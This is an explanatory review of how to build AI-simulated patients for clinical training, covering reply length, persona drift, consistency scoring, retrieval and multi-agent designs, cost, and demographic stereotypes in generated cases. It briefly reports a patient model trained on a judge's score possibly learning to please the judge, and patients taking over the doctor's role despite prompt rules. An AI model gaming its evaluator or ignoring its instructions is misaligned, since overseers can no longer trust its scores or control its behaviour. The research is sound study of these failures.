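The simulated patients averaged 21.0 words per turn and the students 12.2. Emerson and colleagues consider this typical of a real consultation, but they had no human patients for comparison. Some students complained that the patient volunteered findings they hadn't asked about, and others that it only repeated their question with "yes" or "no" added. The patient also used medical terms. One student heard it repeat itself in the same words, voice and rhythm, which is much more obviously mechanical than a repeated line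 of text. The prompt may have encouraged this by supplying fixed sentences, such as "I can't think of anything else right now", for the patient to reuse.

Timing caused the worst problems. If a student murmured "hm", the patient stopped talking and the rest of the answer was lost. If a student paused too long, the patient sometimes began to act as the doctor, although the prompt forbade this in capital letters. Good interviewing can trigger both problems, since clinicians murmur to show they are listening and leave silences so that patients will say more. The problem is older than language models: in *Virtual vs. standardized patients*, a scripted psychiatric patient in virtual reality mistook "ehm" or "ok" for a new question. A better language model won't necessarily help, because the software has to recognise when the student is listening and when they want to speak.

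A voice-only patient also can't wince, look away or sit hunched over. The students in the design workshops pointed out that a learner should see jaundice, the yellowing of the skin in liver disease, without having to ask about it. Adding a body helps only as far as the developers have animated it. The systematic review *GenAI-Supported Virtual Patients in Health Care Education* describes a GPT-4o patient with appendicitis, shown in a headset, who couldn't lift his clothes or turn over for an examination and whose voice lacked natural expression.

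The learner's own voice deserves attention too. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 25 psychotherapy students who had practised aloud with AI patients. Thirteen wanted feedback on how they themselves sounded, which the tool's written transcripts couldn't provide.

### Controls for length and wording

A length limit is the easiest control, and models respond to it. But PatientSim's verbose patients seemed to treat their limit as a target, so the prompt should also allow shorter replies: "Usually answer in under 15 words. One word is often enough."

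Even a short reply can include facts the question didn't call for. Shindo and Uto (2024), in *ChatGPTの過剰回答に対する自己フィードバック機構を組み込んだ医療面接試験向け仮想模擬患者*, built a checker to catch these, using GPT-3.5 as the patient. One small model predicts which facts in the case file the question concerns, and another detects which facts the reply contains. If the reply contains extra facts, the software requests a rewrite, up to five times. In one example, the patient was asked when her symptoms started. She said three weeks ago, with a cold, and then described her cough and phlegm. The rewrite kept only the part about the cold.

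In 297 exchanges, 55 replies contained too much information, and the checker fixed 38 of them (69%). It fixed 16 of 20 in one case but 1 of 7 in another, so a school would need to test it on each new case. Shindo and Uto judged the replies themselves and didn't measure whether the shorter ones sounded more natural.

The evidence on lay vocabulary is weaker. In *Application of Large Language Models in Medical Training Evaluation*, when a GPT-4 patient was asked where it felt unwell, it answered "Processus xiphoideus", the Latin name for the tip of the breastbone. The researchers then told it to speak like an ordinary person without medical knowledge and to answer only the question asked. They measured how accurately the model scored the learner afterwards but not how often it still used jargon, so the study doesn't show how well the instruction worked.

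The wording of the case file probably matters as much. BaHammam's simulated patients often copied phrases from their prompts, so a case writer who uses "non-productive cough" should expect the patient to say it too. "Dry cough, nothing comes up" is safer. The writer can also list terms the patient doesn't know and instruct the patient to ask what they mean.

Asking for "um" and slang can backfire. Saggar and colleagues' prompt requested filler words and colloquial language, and raters complained that the patients overdid the slang and seemed less worried as a result. A few samples of the patient's speech may convey the right amount better than an instruction:

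> She gives short answers and often doesn't finish her sentences. She might say "Three months, about," "No. Well, not really," or "The what?" She doesn't repeat the learner's question back. If she has already answered it, she says so, in different words each time.

None of these studies tested sample speech separately, and the published Texas prompt contains none. The model may copy the samples too often, so the author should read a few complete interviews and replace any line the model keeps repeating. Any clinical fact in a sample must match the case file, because the model may repeat it.

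## Keeping the patient in character through a long conversation

An AI patient can play its assigned character well at the start of an interview and then gradually lose that character, which researchers call "persona drift". The grocery worker, for example, may be wary and brief for the first few minutes, then slowly become as obliging and well organised as a customer-service agent.

### Three failures

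Suppose the grocery worker's persona makes her wary of doctors. Early in the interview, she mentions that her husband drove her to the clinic, a detail the model made up. The invented replies below show what might go wrong later.

| Failure | Late reply | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| She contradicts her persona | "Ask me anything, doctor. I trust you completely." | The persona |
| She contradicts herself | "There's just me at home." | Her earlier replies |
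| She stops being a patient | "I'd suggest a chest X-ray. Shall I list some other possible causes?" | Her role |

Each failure needs its own check. Comparing the patient's replies with the case file won't reveal that she has contradicted herself about her husband, because the file doesn't mention one. A check against her earlier replies can miss a break in persona, because if she has already been too trusting for her persona in ten replies, an eleventh trusting reply is consistent with them.

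Leaving the role is the easiest failure to notice. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) includes a conversation in which a simulated student asks about brain chemistry and then writes the teacher's answer. Some systems check the reply in a separate step and remove any diagnosis or treatment advice before the learner hears it.

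### Why characters fade

Developers train models to be helpful and agreeable, and many researchers blame this training for models drifting out of character. The best evidence comes from *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025), in which seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, played eight fictional characters for over 100 rounds of conversation. The replies gradually came to resemble those of the same model with no character assigned. By the end, software found 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished the two sets of replies. After 102 rounds as a vampire, Gemma 3 27B responded to a question about crack cocaine with "I am programmed to be a safe and helpful AI assistant."

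These results show what the characters drift towards, but they don't show that helpfulness training causes the drift, because all seven models had already had this kind of training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that models with no assigned character drift away from their usual assistant manner, most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy, while conversations about coding stay stable. Models therefore don't always return to the assistant's manner, which also complicates the explanation that helpfulness training causes the drift.

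Another explanation is that the opening instructions lose influence as the conversation grows. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different instructions, such as "Always reply in French." At each round, they asked one copy a test question and checked whether it still followed its instructions. LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, both now old, drifted significantly within eight rounds. When a model writes a word fragment, it gives a weight, called attention, to every earlier fragment in the prompt. In a smaller LLaMA2 model, the share of attention on the instructions stayed almost constant within each reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next.

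Li and colleagues then changed the calculation to give the instructions more weight, and the model followed them better. Repeating the instructions before the other speaker's messages also helped, especially later in the conversation. Lost attention is the only one of the explanations that researchers tested by intervening, but extra weight might strengthen any instruction, even if lost attention didn't cause the drift. Running out of space is not the cause, because Luz de Araujo and colleagues' longest conversations fitted easily into every model's context window.

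The model may also imitate its own recent replies, since each prompt includes them. The evidence for this is indirect. Abdulhai and colleagues found that as conversations grew longer, each of two models gave replies that fitted the persona less well but agreed more with one another. They suggest that out-of-character replies are usually consistent with one another.

Models also copy the other speaker. In one of the printed conversations, a simulated woman from West Virginia repeats word for word her partner's sentence about enjoying the parks around Duluth, and keeps making that claim afterward. Li and colleagues found that a chatbot gradually adopted its partner's instructions. So if a learner keeps using medical jargon, the grocery worker may start using it too. But in both studies the partner was another model, and human learners may affect the patient differently.

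### The claim of 4 to 6 turns

Without careful prompting and control, a role-playing model tends to lose its style beyond 4–6 turns and return to the tone of a "helpful assistant", according to *An Agentic AI Framework for Training General Practitioner Student Skills* (De Marez, Van Nooten and colleagues, 2025). For this claim, they cite an earlier version of a paper by Bodonhelyi and colleagues on two difficult patients played by GPT-4, the "accuser" and the "rationalizer".

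Bodonhelyi and colleagues didn't test how long a persona lasts, but they mention that while they were developing the prompts, the two simulated patients had trouble keeping their style beyond "4–6 prompts" and moved towards a more neutral tone. They don't give the number of conversations or explain how they judged the tone. They report that more detailed descriptions of the patient's mood and situation solved the problem. The figure describes two unfinished prompts for one older model, so it doesn't establish a limit on how long an interview can last.

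Newer measurements show a gradual decline with no sudden break at six turns. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that larger models stayed in character better, though even the largest drifted. Models also stayed in character longer when users asked about the character than when they asked for recipes or travel plans. History-taking is mostly questions about the patient, so it may be one of the easier settings. But a learner who asks the patient "What do you think I should prescribe?" may prompt the model to answer as an assistant.

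De Marez and colleagues had 14 medical students interview their own simulated patients, which ran mainly on Llama 4 models. None of the students reported an inconsistency, and they rated the consistency of the two personalities at 4.2 and 3.9 out of 5. But for each patient, the students' estimates of three of the five personality traits differed clearly from the intended settings, so a patient can seem consistent without showing the intended personality.

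To measure drift in a particular patient, a designer can use the method in *SPASM* (2026). Before each turn, the software sends the model the same few questions about its persona in a separate call, which keeps the questions and answers out of the conversation. It then measures how much the answers have changed. For the grocery worker, one question could be "How do you feel about doctors?"

### Scoring consistency and training on the score

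Abdulhai and colleagues went further and used consistency scores to train a model. Their LLM judge, Llama 3.1 70B, calculates three scores from 0 to 1:

- prompt-to-line consistency = replies that fit the persona ÷ all replies
- line-to-line consistency = replies that conflict with no earlier reply ÷ all replies after the first
- question-and-answer consistency = correct answers about the persona ÷ all answers

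For the first score, the judge receives only the persona and a single reply. For the second, it receives the earlier conversation but not the persona. For the third, it writes five multiple-choice questions from the persona, and the patient model answers them as the conversation proceeds.

Suppose the grocery worker gives ten replies. Two are far too trusting for her persona, and one contradicts something she said earlier. Her prompt-to-line score is 8 ÷ 10, or 0.80, and her line-to-line score is 8 ÷ 9, or 0.89. If she answers the five questions after every reply and gets 45 of the 50 right, her question-and-answer score is 0.90. This last score can be misleading because the model has the persona in its prompt when it answers, so it may correctly describe her as wary even when its replies in the conversation are too trusting.

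The team used the prompt-to-line score as a reward to train Llama 3.1 8B. The model writes a reply, the judge scores it, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The model then continues the conversation, so it also learns from replies late in a long exchange. The training method is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that limits how much each training update can change the model.

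In the patient task, the model plays someone in online therapy, and another plays the therapist. GPT-4o mini wrote 100 patient conditions that combine symptoms, distorted beliefs, personal details and ways of coping. One patient is Alex, an IT technician with imposter syndrome who puts every success down to luck. The team chose therapy partly because simulated patients with depression often seem cured after a few turns.

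The researchers compared PPO with the untrained model, supervised fine-tuning and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO). Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate recorded dialogues. KTO uses existing replies labelled as good or bad, whereas PPO has the model write new ones. The table gives the patients' prompt-to-line scores, which were published in 2025.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | 10 lines | 20 lines | 40 lines | 60 lines | Average |
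|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.738 | 0.680 | 0.638 | 0.571 | 0.657 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.673 | 0.573 | 0.473 | 0.523 | 0.561 |
| KTO | 0.580 | 0.380 | 0.225 | 0.170 | 0.339 |
| PPO | 0.953 | 0.900 | 0.884 | 0.877 | 0.904 |

The paper reports that PPO gave a relative gain of 37.6% over the untrained model's score. The judge rejected about 34% of the untrained model's lines and 10% of the trained model's, so PPO slowed the drift but didn't stop it. Supervised fine-tuning made the patient worse, probably because the recorded dialogues came from untrained models and contained the same faults. Fine-tuning did help in the simulated civic meetings of *Point of Order* (2025), where it cut the average drift in how recognisable each speaker was from 0.128 to 0.080.

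The patients may not have improved as much as their scores did. The researchers used the same measure to train the model with PPO and to test it, so the model may partly have learned to give answers that the judge scores highly. The test also reused existing personas, so it doesn't show how the model would handle a new case.

The judge also makes odd decisions. When Alex says that one wrong move could bring everything crashing down, the judge marks the line as out of character, although people with imposter syndrome commonly fear being found out. In a conversation with a simulated student, the judge three times explains that a line fits the persona and then marks it as inconsistent. On patient lines, the judge agreed with human raters 88% of the time, but the raters agreed with one another only 75% of the time. The average agreement between raters, corrected for chance and with 1 as perfect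 agreement, is 0.063 in the paper's text and 0.303 in its table. Both figures are low, so the raters don't seem to share a clear idea of what counts as consistent.

Choosing another model might have achieved much the same result. Mistral 7B, which is about the same size as Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.863 as a patient without extra training. Larger models weren't reliably better. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.639 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.459, though both scored above 0.97 as ordinary chat partners. But Abdulhai and colleagues noticed that Mistral's dialogue was much less varied than Llama 3.1 8B's, and a patient who says nearly the same thing every time is easy to score as consistent.

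### Patients who never change their minds

In another printed example, the patient is Henry, a construction manager who hides his frustration behind jokes and thinks talking about feelings is a waste of time. The therapist keeps gently asking what he is afraid of, and he finally admits that people might find out he isn't as "put together" as he pretends. The judge marks this line as inconsistent because Henry is supposed to be reluctant to show emotion.

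For a counselling student, that admission is the goal of the conversation. The judge evaluates each line alone, so it can't distinguish whether Henry opened up after careful questioning or for no reason. A model trained on this reward learns to avoid both. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes. GPT-4o mini rated the patients' adaptivity after training at only 40%, compared with 72% for the chat partners and 75% for the students. The paper gives no ratings from before training, so training may not have caused the low rating.

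Prompts can produce the same rigidity. Early versions of Bodonhelyi and colleagues' patients kept refusing therapy in almost the same words, even after ten exchanges and long explanations from expert testers. The team then added its rules for when a patient may give way. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), some novice counsellors valued stubborn AI patients as preparation for real ones, but one described a patient as stuck "in a loop" of refusal.

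Real patients also correct themselves. If the grocery worker says her cough began at Christmas and then adds, "No, wait, it was before that, my sister was still here," a line-to-line check may count a contradiction. The correction is believable because she acknowledges it. A silent change of date would just confuse the learner. The author can write down which things may change and why:

> Her symptoms, dates and medicines stay the same throughout. If she gets one wrong, she notices and corrects herself. She is wary at first, but agrees to a chest X-ray once the learner has asked what worries her and explained what the X-ray is for.

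The judge should receive these rules and the conversation so far. It can then check whether the learner did what the rule requires before the patient changed her mind.

### Keeping a running record

Most schools can't retrain a model, but they can keep restating the patient's details in the prompt. Bodonhelyi and colleagues insert the full patient description six messages before the learner's latest one, so it stays near the end of the prompt. A running state also records what has happened in the interview.

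The Texas comparison, *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, paired a record of the patient's state with the ten latest messages and updated the record every four clinician turns. The record starts from the case file and lists important clinical findings and what the patient hasn't yet disclosed. Other systems, such as the one in *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios*, also record the patient's trust.

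Ten messages make five exchanges, so updating every four turns lets the software record each exchange before it drops out of view. If it updated every six turns and read only the latest ten messages, the first exchange would be gone before the first update. The updates add little processing, since a twenty-turn interview needs only about five. All ten models in the comparison used the running state, so we can't tell from the study how much it helped.

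After four questions, the grocery worker's state might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Already disclosed | Dry cough for three months; has stopped smoking |
| Not yet disclosed | Fear of cancer; blood-pressure tablet |
| Mood | Wary, but answering questions |

One entry is wrong. When the learner asked about smoking in the third question, she said, "I've cut down." The model that updated the record turned this into "has stopped smoking", and the mistake can now outlast the evidence against it:

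1. At the update after turn 8, the ten latest messages begin at turn 4. The model can no longer see what she actually said, so it keeps the entry.
2. At turn 9, the learner asks how many cigarettes she smokes a day. She follows the record and answers, "None. I gave up."
3. At the update after turn 12, the model sees this reply, which agrees with the record. The mistake now looks like a confirmed fact.

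The case file still lists the patient as a smoker, so the prompt contains two conflicting statements and the model could follow either. A line-to-line check might also miss the problem, because someone who has cut down may later quit smoking.

The safest remedy is to leave clinical facts out of the running state and take them only from the case file. The state then needs to hold only what changes during the interview, such as the patient's mood and which facts she has disclosed. It should record anything she has said about herself in her exact words, with the turn number (e.g. "Turn 3: 'I've cut down'"), because a quotation leaves much less room for error in the next update than a summary does.

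The software can also rebuild the record from the full transcript at each update instead of revising the previous version. The ten-message limit can still apply to the prompt that produces the patient's replies.

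## Choosing between a single prompt, retrieval, several models and further training

Updating a running record already takes a second model call, in addition to the one that writes the patient's reply. Many developers go further and use several calls to produce each reply, or train the model on patients' dialogue. These additions bring delay, expense or new kinds of mistakes, so they are justified only if they clearly improve on the simplest design.

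### One long prompt

With a single prompt, the software sends the model everything in one call and shows the learner the reply unchanged. A teacher can set this up in an ordinary chat service. When a reply goes wrong, there is only one document to search for the cause.

The main objection to putting a whole case in the prompt used to be lack of space. Li and Lebai Lutfi cite cases that took about 2,000 tokens (words or word fragments) when the model's context window held only 4,096, so a case filled about half the window before the conversation began. Current windows are many times larger, so this matters much less now.

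The remaining weakness is that, from the first question, the prompt contains every fact. In one step, the model has to work out which facts the question concerns, whether the patient would know them, how she would phrase them and what she would hold back. If it gets any of these wrong, the learner sees the mistake.

### Retrieving the facts for each question

Retrieval narrows what the model receives:

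1. Before the interview, the software divides the case file into short facts and files each under a topic.
2. When the learner asks the grocery worker whether she smokes, the software selects the facts about smoking.
3. It sends those facts, the persona and the conversation to the model that writes the reply.

The AIPatient system stores its facts in a knowledge graph, a network whose points (nodes) stand for things such as patients, symptoms and allergies, and whose lines (edges) show how they are related. *Simulated patient systems powered by large language model-based AI agents* (2024) describes how a language model extracted these items from 1,500 hospital records, producing 15,441 nodes and 26,882 edges. During the interview, a retrieval agent (a model call with its own instructions and job) searches the graph.

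Li and Lebai Lutfi report that the graph and its agents together raised AIPatient's accuracy from 68.94% to 94.15%. On questions about family and social history, it rose from 13.33% to 85.56%. A model with the whole record in its prompt would be unlikely to get about 87% of those questions wrong, so the weaker version was probably a poor retrieval system rather than a plain prompt.

The review also gives a second set of figures for the same system:

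| Version of AIPatient, as the review lists it | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Role-based prompts | 81.4% |
| Layered graph | 97.42% |
| Graph with conversation history and examples | 97.85% |
| Graph with several agents | 97.85% |

By these numbers, the graph accounts for nearly all the gain, and the extra agents add less than half a point. The review's abstract lists 16.02% as an accuracy, but it is the difference between the first two rows. Because the two sets of figures conflict, neither is a safe basis for deciding to build a graph.

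The graph has about 18 edges per record, so one patient's facts would fit on a page. A graph helps a school search or maintain 1,500 patients, but a single patient's facts would fit into a prompt without one. The review says that another graph system, MedDiT, uses far fewer tokens, but elsewhere notes that its developers reported no performance figures.

A later graph in *AIPatient Arena* (2026) has 9,682 nodes and serves as the answer key for consultations that test AI doctors. A language model extracted about 74% of the nodes from free-text notes. If the model misreads "no history of asthma" as asthma, the simulated patient will report asthma and the answer key will also list it. Finding the error requires checking the original note.

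When retrieval fails, the simulated patient typically denies something that is true. For example, a learner might ask the grocery worker, "Do you take anything for your heart?" The software searches her cardiac history and finds nothing, because her tablet is filed under blood pressure. The model then answers "No", although many patients would have mentioned the tablet. To prevent this, the designer can send a short set of core facts with every question, including her medicines and allergies, and tell the model that the selected facts are not the whole file.

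### Five agents for one reply

Qu and colleagues combine retrieval with four other jobs. The first agent in the table works before the interview. The second also starts before the interview, when it divides up the record.

| Agent | What it works from | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Character mapping | The case record and the teacher's choice of age, personality and communication barriers | A personality profile, spelled out as hidden aims, defences and thresholds for reacting |
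| Memory management | The case record and the learner's question | The few facts that bear on the question |
| Information processing | The learner's question | The question's type and quality, with a matching instruction for the reply |
| Language generation | The profile, facts, instruction and conversation | A draft reply |
| Rethinking | The draft | The same reply, or a corrected one |

For example, a learner asks, "Where have you been feeling uncomfortable recently?" The third agent classes this as a good open question and selects a matching instruction. The second finds the main complaint and the present illness. The fourth writes an answer, and the fifth checks that the answer doesn't repeat the question, show a doctor's knowledge or give away too much.

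The team compared three versions of this design with one single-model patient. All results date from June 2026.

| Version | Accurate replies | Misleading replies | Role-play, out of 40 | Turns to collect every fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Qwen3-32B | 97.44% | 4.72% | 38.83 | 7.5 |
| Five agents, Qwen3-32B | 96.15% | 1.28% | 39.67 | 13 |
| Five agents, DeepSeek-V3 | 97.44% | 1.39% | 39.17 | 6.3 |
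| Five agents, GPT-4o | 94.87% | 2.56% | 37.33 | 11.5 |

Five physicians from a Beijing dental hospital rated the first three measures on dental cases, without knowing which version had written which reply. The turn counts come from an automated doctor that kept asking questions until it had all the facts, and GPT-4 judged which facts the patient had revealed. GPT-4 also scored role-play in five specialties, but it had also written the test questions, and the researchers treat those scores as exploratory.

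An accurate reply contains no logical error or clinical inconsistency. A misleading reply, a harmful kind of unsupported addition, is medically wrong and uses information that isn't in the case record. With Qwen3-32B, the five agents cut misleading replies from 4.72% to 1.28% but didn't improve accuracy. The two Qwen versions differ in accuracy by about one reply in 78, which isn't statistically significant.

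If errors were independent, the single model would give at least one misleading reply in about 58% of 18-turn interviews, compared with about 21% for the five agents.

But the comparison was uneven, because the single model received only the teacher's short description of the patient, while the five-agent system expanded the same description into a full profile. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that the better prompt may explain part of the difference. They also didn't test the system with each agent removed in turn, so although they suspect that retrieval reduced the inventions, the final check could equally have done so.

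The choice of model mattered at least as much as the design. With GPT-4o, the five agents scored worse than a single Qwen3-32B on both accuracy and role-play. With DeepSeek-V3, the patient revealed every fact in about six turns, even faster than the single model. Designers therefore can't assume that adding agents will slow disclosure.

### Checking and rewriting the draft

Developers can also use a draft check by itself. The software writes a reply, compares it with a list of faults, and either sends it or generates a new one. Shindo and Uto's checker repaired 38 of 55 replies that gave too much information, and it is one of the few checkers whose benefit has been measured separately.

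In ResidencyRL, Google's project for training AI doctors, the patient checks its own draft within a single call to Gemini 3.5 Flash. Liévin and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Find the questions in the doctor's message.
2. Look up the answers in the scenario.
3. Draft a reply.
4. Check the draft against eleven failure modes. These include revealing the model's reasoning, describing something physiologically inconsistent, knowing more than the patient could, mixing topics and cooperating too readily.

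This avoids the wait for a second model, but the model has to check its own answers, and in the sample interview it missed a mistake. The doctor asks about cigarettes, alcohol and recreational drugs in a single turn, and the patient answers, "No, nothing else." Her file says she has one or two drinks at weekends. The rule that she answers only the first of several questions may have caused the mistake, since "No" is correct for cigarettes.

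The researchers didn't measure how many errors the check removes. Clinicians judged 99 of 100 encounters realistic in another part of the project, but those encounters used a different patient agent, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of the eleven checks.

De Marez and colleagues use different models for different steps of their simulated general-practice patients' replies. Llama 4 Scout classifies each question by the kind of answer it needs. If the case doesn't contain the answer and medical knowledge would help, the software searches a collection of evidence-based articles. Llama 4 Maverick drafts the reply, and GPT-4o mini edits it, keeping to the patient's personality and removing diagnoses, treatment proposals and stage directions.

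The article search is an unusual way to fill gaps in the patient's file. If the file doesn't say how long a symptom has lasted, the patient can give a typical duration for the disease. This keeps invented details medically sound, but it also makes every patient more like a textbook case. The students who tried the system rated medical realism at 3.93 and 3.64 out of 5 for the two cases, but they had no single-prompt version to compare it with.

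A third approach rewrites the reply in stages. The Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing framework by Jiang and colleagues first works out the medical facts, then adds the patient's personality and emotion, and finally adjusts the wording to suit the patient's memory, understanding and fluency. For instance, when a doctor suggests postponing a gastroscopy, an anxious patient objects that the cause may remain unknown, and repeats the objection after the doctor explains.

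The team gave models real doctors' questions and compared the answers with patients' replies from a gastroenterology clinic. This is a better benchmark than actors or invented dialogue, but only 150 of the 591 patients in the final collection came from the clinic. Qwen2.5-72B generated the others from existing cases, and people then checked them. About three-quarters of the reference patients are therefore probably model-written, which may help to explain why Qwen2.5-72B matched the reference wording best among the models tested without the framework.

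A smaller Qwen model judged the replies from 1 to 5. These are its scores for four versions:

| Version | Persona | Facts | Naturalness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.748 | 3.795 | 3.824 | 3.780 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with three stages | 3.905 | 3.918 | 3.942 | 3.937 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.870 | 3.896 | 3.914 | 3.910 |
| Qwen2.5-72B with three stages | 3.939 | 3.956 | 3.970 | 3.969 |

All the gains are small. Jiang and colleagues tested the stages separately on the 7B model, which few teams have done. The personality stage alone scored 3.821 for persona. All three stages in the wrong order, with the facts last, scored 3.816, so adding the other two stages in that order did not improve the persona score. The personality stage also raised the score for facts more than the fact stage did. The judge may have given livelier replies higher scores on every measure.

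### Fine-tuning on patient dialogue

Fine-tuning happens before the interview. Developers collect consultations, pair each with its medical record where they can, and train the model to produce the patient's next line. Each reply then needs only one call to the model. Low-rank adaptation reduces the computing resources needed for training by adjusting only a small set of added parameters and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

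The best-known gain from further training is in Qwen2.5-72B, whose contradiction rate fell from 4.97% to 0.31%. According to Li and Lebai Lutfi, the training data was MedDialog, a collection of medical conversations. The contradiction rate didn't include added details, so a trained patient could still invent as many of them as before.

Human-likeness also improved, from 28% to 87%, but training may have more than doubled the share of irrelevant replies. The review lists an "information-related response rate" of 2.08% for the untrained model and 4.79% for the trained one. A simulated patient who gave information in under 5% of replies would be useless, so these figures more likely count irrelevant replies.

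A fine-tuned model learns whatever its examples contain. If the patients in those examples mention things that aren't in their records, the model will do the same. In Abdulhai and colleagues' study, fine-tuning on model-written dialogue made simulated therapy patients less consistent, while reinforcement learning made them more consistent. The school also has to repeat the training whenever it moves to a newer model.

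### Delay and cost

Calls that wait for each other add up. The table applies the published delays to an 18-turn interview.

| System | Delay per reply | Waiting over 18 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents, Qwen3-32B | about 3 seconds | about 54 seconds |
| General-practice patient, by voice | 3.4 seconds of processing and a 3-second listening pause | nearly 2 minutes |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on | over 18 seconds | over 5 minutes |

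Qu and colleagues switched off reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, in both the five-agent system and the single-model patient because they found the delay unacceptable. The five agents took only slightly longer than the single model, partly because the memory agent searches the sections of the record in parallel. The average reply time for the general-practice patient leaves out the slowest replies, and students still listed processing time among the things to improve.

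Where possible, slow work is best done before or after the conversation, when nobody is waiting for a spoken reply. De Marez and colleagues use GPT-4.1 to write the case and check it for inconsistencies beforehand, and to prepare the detailed feedback afterwards.

Making more calls doesn't always raise the bill much, because providers usually charge by the token. The five-agent version that used the fewest tokens needed about 1,220 per turn, less than the 2,000-token case descriptions that single-prompt systems resend with every question. With Qwen3-32B, however, the five agents used more tokens than the single model. Programming and testing five sets of instructions will probably cost a school more than the tokens do.

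### Whether newer models still need the extra steps

Better models seem to need less help. The three stages improved Qwen2.5-72B about half as much as they improved Qwen2.5-7B. DeepSeek-V3 scored 3.936 for persona without any of the stages, almost the same as Qwen2.5-72B with all three. In the dental test, the single model scored 38.83 out of 40, which left little room for the five agents to improve on it. ResidencyRL, which runs on a newer model than the other systems here, uses one reasoning call per reply.

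None of this settles the question, because the two Qwen models differ in size but belong to the same generation, and scores close to the top of a scale can't rise much. None of these studies included a proper test, which would give a current model the same facts and persona text in two designs, one prompt and several agents, with reasoning on and off. A school can run a small version of this test with a few of its own cases, and should do so before paying for an elaborate system.

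Newer models have removed the shortage of prompt space and have probably narrowed the gap in factual accuracy and fluency. Other advantages don't depend on how good the model is. Keeping a hidden fact out of the prompt stops any model from leaking it, and retrieval still makes disclosure easier to log.

### Which design to choose

| Situation | Start with | Add if testing shows a need |
|---|---|---|
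| A teacher with one case | One long prompt on a strong current model | A draft check in the same call |
| A school with hundreds of cases | One shared set of instructions, with each case stored as short labelled facts | Retrieval, or a separate checker |
| A school that must keep data on its own machines | One prompt on an open model | Several agents or stages, then fine-tuning |

A teacher with one case will get more from an hour on the case file than from any of these additions. If the replies are too long or the patient seems to know too much, the teacher can list these faults at the end of the prompt and ask the model to check each draft reply for them. Letting the model reason before it replies is also worth trying, as long as the patient still answers within a few seconds.

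With hundreds of cases, nobody can tune each prompt by hand. If the school stores the facts under fixed labels, it can correct a rule once for every patient and easily add retrieval later. An ordinary database is enough unless staff need to search across patients, such as for everyone with asthma and a penicillin allergy. Results from a few cases may not hold for the rest. The text of the five-agent patients' replies matched the case record least well in paediatrics, where Qu and colleagues suggest simulating a parent instead of the child.

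Elaborate designs make the most sense for a school that has to run everything itself, because it may be limited to a small model. With three stages, Qwen2.5-7B scored slightly above the plain 72B model on all four of the judge's measures, despite being about a tenth of the size. Qwen3-32B is another option. Its weights need about 64 GB at 16 bits per parameter, or 16 GB if the school compresses them to 4 bits and accepts some loss of quality.

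Every step has to run on the premises. The general-practice system drafts its replies with open Llama models, but it then sends each draft to GPT-4o mini and gets its voices from an outside company. A school that copied it would send every reply off the premises. A model fine-tuned on real consultations can reproduce parts of them, so the school would have to guard the model as closely as the records themselves.

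## Checking the patients for demographic stereotypes

A school with hundreds of AI patients will probably have a model write most of them, and each one may look believable on its own, like the grocery worker who smokes. But if every shop worker smokes and every lawyer jogs, learners will find that they can guess a patient's habits from the job, and they may stop asking lawyers about cigarettes. Nobody would notice this from a single conversation, because a lawyer who jogs isn't unusual, so someone has to count how often jobs and habits occur together across many patients.

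A model can produce such a collection even if each answer is reasonable on its own. Suppose 60% of people with some disease are women, and the model always picks the more likely sex. If a teacher asks for one typical patient, a woman is a sensible answer. But if the teacher asks a thousand times, all of the patients will be women, instead of about 60% of them.

### Who appears in the cases

For *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts* (2025), Veenhuizen and O’Malley asked two OpenAI models to invent 250 British patients each and did not specify age, sex or ethnicity. None of the 500 was under 25 or over 56, so all were younger than the grocery worker, who is 62. Men made up 64.7% of GPT-3.5's patients and 92.8% of those from a July 2024 model that the paper calls GPT-4-mini. The second model named 186 of its 250 patients John. Software that infers ethnicity from names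 found no Asian or Black patients in the GPT-3.5 group, but it would also miss a Black patient with a name such as John Smith.

Those models are old, and teachers usually ask for a patient with a particular disease. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of request, using a method that Zack and colleagues had applied to GPT-4 in 2024. They had two newer models write 1,000 short patient cases for each of 18 conditions, all set in the United States. For each condition, they subtracted each group's share of real patients from its share of the written cases. If 60% of the written HIV patients were Black and 40% of real ones were, the error would be +20 percentage points. They treated errors of more than 20 points in either direction as significant.

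| Model | Conditions with a significant error for race | Conditions with a significant error for gender | Median error for Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (published 2024) | 12 of 18 | 12 of 18 | +15 points |
| o3-mini (published 2026) | 14 of 18 | 10 of 18 | +44 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 (published 2026) | 16 of 18 | 12 of 18 | +31 points |

Black patients were too common among cases of conditions that people associate with Black people, such as sarcoidosis, lupus and high blood pressure. Both newer models also exaggerated the majority gender's share, as a model that always picks the likelier option would.

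o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, but this didn't help. In a sample of 20 cases, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning used phrases such as "more prevalent in" to choose the patient's group, but never an actual percentage. Docking and colleagues suspect that reasoning of this kind strengthens the stereotype. That is plausible, but they compared their results with Zack's published figures instead of running GPT-4 again on the same prompts, so the increase since GPT-4 is less certain than the bias itself.

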